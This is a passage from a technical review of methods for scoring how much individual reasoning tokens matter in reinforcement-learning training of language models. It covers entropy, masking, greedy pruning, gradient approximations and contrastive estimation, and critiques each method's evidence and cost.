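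Other evidence comes from substituting the first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its GSM8K answers with a token of a given probability rank, then let it continue as usual. The most probable first token had an average probability of 0.653 and led to a correct answer 87.69% of the time. The 20th-ranked token had an average probability of 0.000013 but led to a correct answer 85.41% of the time.

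Low probability therefore doesn't make a token harmful. It is less clear whether the result also counts against entropy as a score, because Kim and No regard the first token as a low-entropy position. But if the top token has a probability of 0.653, the entropy is at least 0.65, close to the cut-off for the top fifth of tokens by entropy in Wang and colleagues' sample. On many prompts, the first token may have high entropy that makes little difference to success.

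The choice of first token did affect the rest of the text. Even after Kim and No removed the first token, answers that began with the 20th-ranked token varied more in meaning than ordinary samples. The small difference in accuracy is an average over many problems, so larger gains and losses on individual problems could have cancelled out.

### Combining entropy with a reference model

Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, add a second signal, the difference between the model in training and a fixed reference model. They multiply the two:

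score = d × (H / log V)^κ, with d = 1 − Σ √[q(w) r(w)].

Here q and r are the next-token probabilities of the current and reference models, H is the current model's entropy, V is the vocabulary size, and κ sets the weight given to entropy. The difference d is 0 if the two models agree and 1 if they have no possible token in common. The entropy term is meant to filter out positions where the model has moved far from the reference but is confidently wrong.

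In correct answers, tokens with higher scores receive more credit. In wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues replace d with 1 − d, so that training does not penalize the model for exploring. Calculating the score requires the reference model's probabilities, which GRPO, the algorithm they build on, already computes, and training takes only 3.6% longer.

With Qwen2.5-32B, this method reached 60.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for DAPO. But it is hard to see from the formula how the scores could explain the gain. Suppose training has changed a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 90:10. Then d is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.33. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so dividing the entropy by log V gives 0.027. With κ = 1, the score is about 0.003. At the method's setting, the token gets only about 0.6% more credit than one with a score of zero. A κ close to zero would allow larger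 differences, but entropy would then have little effect on the score.

The ranking of tokens can still be informative when the weights are nearly equal. Perturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest scores caused a loss of 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. This is direct evidence that the highest-scoring tokens, as a group, matter more than average. In a 2,000-token answer, though, that group contains 100 tokens, and a few of them could account for most of the loss.

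### Masking part of the answer

A more direct way to find out whether the final result depends on some piece of text is to hide it. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a span of the reasoning with padding tokens, which normally only fill empty space in a batch. They then measure how far the probability of the final answer A falls:

score = log P(A | question, reasoning) − log P(A | question, reasoning with the span masked).

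The model can compute the probability of each answer token in one pass over the existing text and the answer, without generating new text. Masking every token separately would take 200 to 500 passes per answer. Khandoga and colleagues mask whole equations and sentences, up to ten per answer, so 5 to 10 passes are usually enough. A span such as "23 + 45 = 68" is also easier to interpret than the separate digits. The extra passes lengthened training by 32% to 74%.

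They used the scores to weight tokens during DAPO training on GSM8K. For comparison, they trained with uniform weights, random weights, and inverted weights that favoured the least important spans. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Masking scores | Uniform | Random | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
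| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The masking scores did best for all three models and the inverted scores did worst, which is better evidence for the masking scores than a gain over uniform weights alone. But the gains were only about one point, and the final difference from uniform weights was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B. The scores did not consistently help on code generation.

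Khandoga and colleagues conclude from the inverted weights that the scores capture "genuine causal structure", but a simpler rule might produce the same order. Long spans tended to have higher scores, and chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the highest-scoring spans as among low-scoring ones. Weighting every equation more heavily would be a useful control, especially since Ruan and colleagues found that training on numbers alone gave one model part of the gain from their method.

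According to the published scores, about 11% of spans lowered the log-probability of the answer by more than 500. The answer is a short number and can't plausibly become that much less likely, so the scores are probably on a different scale from the formula. This wouldn't change the ranking of the spans.

The score also uses the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. Of the 13,737 spans in the analysis, 83% came from wrong answers. For those spans, a high score means that the span supports the wrong answer, so the score alone doesn't show whether a span helps the model reach the right one.

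### Deleting tokens one at a time

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, delete tokens instead of masking them. They call their method greedy pruning, by analogy with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token at each step, while greedy pruning removes the token whose loss does the least harm. "Greedy" therefore refers to the order of deletion here, and the model generates no text. The method works like this:

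1. Try deleting each remaining token of the reasoning separately.
2. Calculate the likelihood of the text after each deletion.
3. Permanently delete the token whose removal leaves the likelihood highest.
4. Repeat until the reasoning is short enough.

The tokens that remain longest count as the most important. Unlike a single round of masking, this process can handle repeated information. If the reasoning states a result twice, deleting one copy may do little harm, but the other then becomes essential. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that a ranking from the first round became a poor guide to later deletions, so a token's importance depended on which others remained.

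The drawback is that this method, though it generates no text, can be slower than one that does. Cutting 250 tokens of reasoning to 70% of their length takes about 16,000 passes through the model. Pruning 8,000 GSM8K solutions took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 72 GPU-seconds per solution. Ruan and colleagues' greedy substitution test, which does generate text, took roughly 14 GPU-seconds per answer for a model of similar size, on older A100 GPUs.

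The meaning of the ranking depends on which likelihood one tries to preserve. By default, Singh and Hakkani-Tür use the joint log-probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer, rather than the more obvious log P(A | question, remaining reasoning), the log-probability of the final answer alone. The joint version includes each remaining token's own log-probability, so a word with a probability of 0.1 contributes log 0.1 = −2.3. Deleting that word raises the total unless doing so lowers the log-probability of the later text by more than 2.3. Deleting a near-certain digit gains almost nothing, because its log-probability is close to zero, and may make later calculations less likely.

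The joint version therefore tends to discard unlikely words and keep predictable ones, whether or not they affect the result. It preserved numbers and symbols and removed pronouns early. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also trained weaker models on the shortened solutions, and these models did better with solutions pruned by the joint version than with solutions pruned using only the final answer.

A small neural network can predict the deletion scores from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. After training on 200 GSM8K examples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual scores on 1,000 others. The network could replace thousands of passes through the model with one, but it predicts the effect of deleting a token, not the result of sampling continuations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür caution that the rankings aren't causal explanations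 of the model's internal computation.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if any one of the numbers that produce it changed slightly. One backward pass through the model calculates the gradients for all tokens, so there is no need to mask each token separately.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this to approximate two interventions on the model's internal states. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's residual state. A token's necessity is how much the correct answer's log-probability falls when the token's residual state is set to zero. Its sufficiency is how much that log-probability rises when the model is given only the question and the last residual state is replaced with that token's.

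Let h be the token's residual state at some layer and e the final state when the model sees only the question. The approximations are

necessity ≈ g · h and sufficiency ≈ g₀ · (h − e),

where g and g₀ are the gradients of the answer's log-probability with and without the reasoning. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Zhao and colleagues compute these values at every layer, give more weight to layers that push the model towards the answer, and combine the two scores. This takes two backward passes per solution, regardless of its length.

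On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 30% of tokens with the highest approximate necessity included 72% of the 30% ranked highest by exact interventions. For sufficiency, the overlap was 68%. Random selection would give 30%. The approximations are useful for ranking tokens with less computation, though more than a quarter of the tokens they selected differed from the exact selection.

Gradients can miss important tokens when a result has more than one source. If the reasoning contains the final number twice, either copy alone may make the answer almost certain. A small change to one copy then has almost no effect, so the gradients for both are close to zero, even though removing both copies would matter a great deal.

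The exact interventions also rank tokens differently. On 100 MATH solutions, the top 30% of tokens for necessity and the top 30% for sufficiency overlapped by only 28%, slightly less than chance. Zhao and colleagues see the two measures as complementary, and combining them worked better than either alone for choosing which tokens to keep in shortened training examples. With so little overlap, though, a close approximation to one intervention can be almost no help in predicting another's scores.

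### Comparing a positive and a negative model

Lin and colleagues wanted to find critical tokens in a large training set without running 64 rollouts at every token. Their method, contrastive estimation, trains two extra models. They sample 64 answers to each problem, then fine-tune a positive model on one randomly chosen correct answer per problem and a negative model on wrong answers. To choose the wrong answers, they take the most common wrong results until these cover half of all wrong answers, then use one solution for each result.

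Each model then gives a probability to every token in a wrong answer. With P⁺ for the positive model and P⁻ for the negative one, the score is

s = P⁺(w)^(1+β) × P⁻(w)^(−β) / Z.

The constant Z makes the scores of all possible tokens at a position add up to 1. Lin and colleagues set β to 1. A low score suggests that a token is critical.

There is a good theoretical reason to compare these models. Suppose the positive model perfectly reproduces the tokens in successful rollouts from a prefix, and the negative model those in failed ones. If p is the success probability before the token and s(w) the success probability after it, then

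P⁺(w) = q(w) s(w) / p and P⁻(w) = q(w) [1 − s(w)] / (1 − p).

Dividing the token's probability given success by its probability given failure gives the odds of success after the token relative to the odds before it. With perfect models and a known p, one could calculate the prefix drop exactly without rollouts.

Lin and colleagues' formula raises P⁺ to a higher power than this ratio does. The next table applies the formula to the first word of Maya's answer, where p is 0.88.

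| First word | Success after it | P⁺ | P⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.756 | 0.292 | 0.946 |
| She | 0.65 | 0.148 | 0.583 | 0.018 |
| Maya | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.036 |

"She" has the lowest score, as it should. But "Maya" scores almost as low, although it reduces the success probability by only 0.03, compared with 0.23 for "She". Its score is low partly because "Maya" is an unlikely word. If the two models' probabilities were identical for every token, each token's score would equal its probability.

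The practical models also only approximate the ideal ones. The positive model is trained on one correct solution per problem, and the negative model only on the more common mistakes. Lin and colleagues support the scores with training results but don't report how often the scores agree with their rollout labels, so we don't know how well the scores recover those labels. They could have checked this on the 200 answers they had labelled with rollouts, since scoring them would take just two passes per answer.

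The method trains with a version of DPO that weights each token of a rejected answer by 1 − s, where s is the token's score. Across three models, this version averaged 77.2% on GSM8K and 33.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% and 32.3% for the best alternative. Because likely tokens usually have high scores, the weighting also stops training from penalising the ordinary text that right and wrong answers share. A test that used one minus the original model's probability as the weight would show how much the two extra models add.

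Lin and colleagues estimate that contrastive estimation takes 0.002% as much computation as rollouts on GSM8K. That figure excludes generating the 64 answers per problem used to build the training sets. Their rollout count implies answers of about 135 tokens, so 64 answers to each of 7,500 problems come to about 65 million tokens. This alone is about 1.5% of the 4.4 billion tokens in their rollout estimate, or roughly 700 times the published share. The saving is still large, and DPO would require some of those answers anyway.

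### Direct and total effects

Masking, pruning and gradients leave the later text as the model first wrote it, so they measure only a token's direct effect on the final answer. In a rollout, the token can also change the text that follows, which can in turn change the answer, so rollouts measure the total effect.

The answer in the Maya example was "The pens cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars, so Maya gets 20 − 8 = 12 dollars back." If we mask the first 8, the probability of 12 might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the subtraction still contains the right price. If we instead replace that 8 with a 6 and let the model continue, it writes 20 − 6 = 14. The direct effect is almost zero, while the substitution effect on success is −0.98.

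Masking can also make tokens look important when their prefix drop is close to zero. Suppose the model writes its final answer on a separate line, and we mask the whole calculation "20 − 8 = 12". The model now has to do the subtraction without writing it down, so the probability of 12 might fall to 0.60. In rollouts from just before the calculation, the model would nearly always write it again, so the prefix drop is close to zero.

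One of Khandoga and colleagues' examples shows how later text can affect the scores. The problem asks how many of 36 dishes a man can eat if he avoids mango. The solution calculates "36 − 10 + 2 = 28", then repeats that he can eat 28 dishes. Masking the calculation had a smaller effect than masking any other span. Khandoga and colleagues say this is because the subtraction is mechanical once the number of dishes containing mango is known. But the next line still contains the answer, which could also explain the small effect.

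Masking the step that finds that 6 dishes contain fresh mango had the largest effect. This is harder to explain, because the next calculations repeat the 6 and lead to the correct total. The padding itself may have disrupted the model. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that models don't see padding in the middle of a text during training, so they may react to it differently than to missing information.

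In principle, contrastive estimation avoids this limitation because its two models learn from complete answers whose later text was free to vary. If many answers that begin with "She" turn out wrong, the negative model can learn that pattern even when the mistake comes much later. Entropy measures neither effect, since it depends only on the choices at one position.

### How closely a score can match an intervention

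A score that needs no continuations is unlikely to match an intervention perfectly, because the intervention's results vary with how we carry it out. Suppose we label tokens by replacing each with the second most probable alternative, then repeat the test with the third. If the two sets of labels agree at 80% of positions, we shouldn't expect a general score to agree with either set much more often than that. Measuring this agreement before evaluating a score gives us a realistic target for its accuracy.

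Sampling noise lowers the target further. Suppose the true prefix drops in a set of tokens have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 64 rollouts per side measure each one with a standard error of 0.088. The highest correlation that even a perfect score could be expected to have with those measurements is

√[0.05² / (0.05² + 0.088²)] ≈ 0.49.

A correlation of 0.4 would then be an excellent result, although it might look weak next to the 0.88 that Singh and Hakkani-Tür report. Their deletion scores are calculated exactly, so they contain no sampling noise. With 1,000 rollouts per side, the standard error falls to 0.022 and the limit on the correlation rises to about 0.91. Measuring a few hundred tokens carefully would therefore be a better test of a score than a noisy scan of many complete answers.
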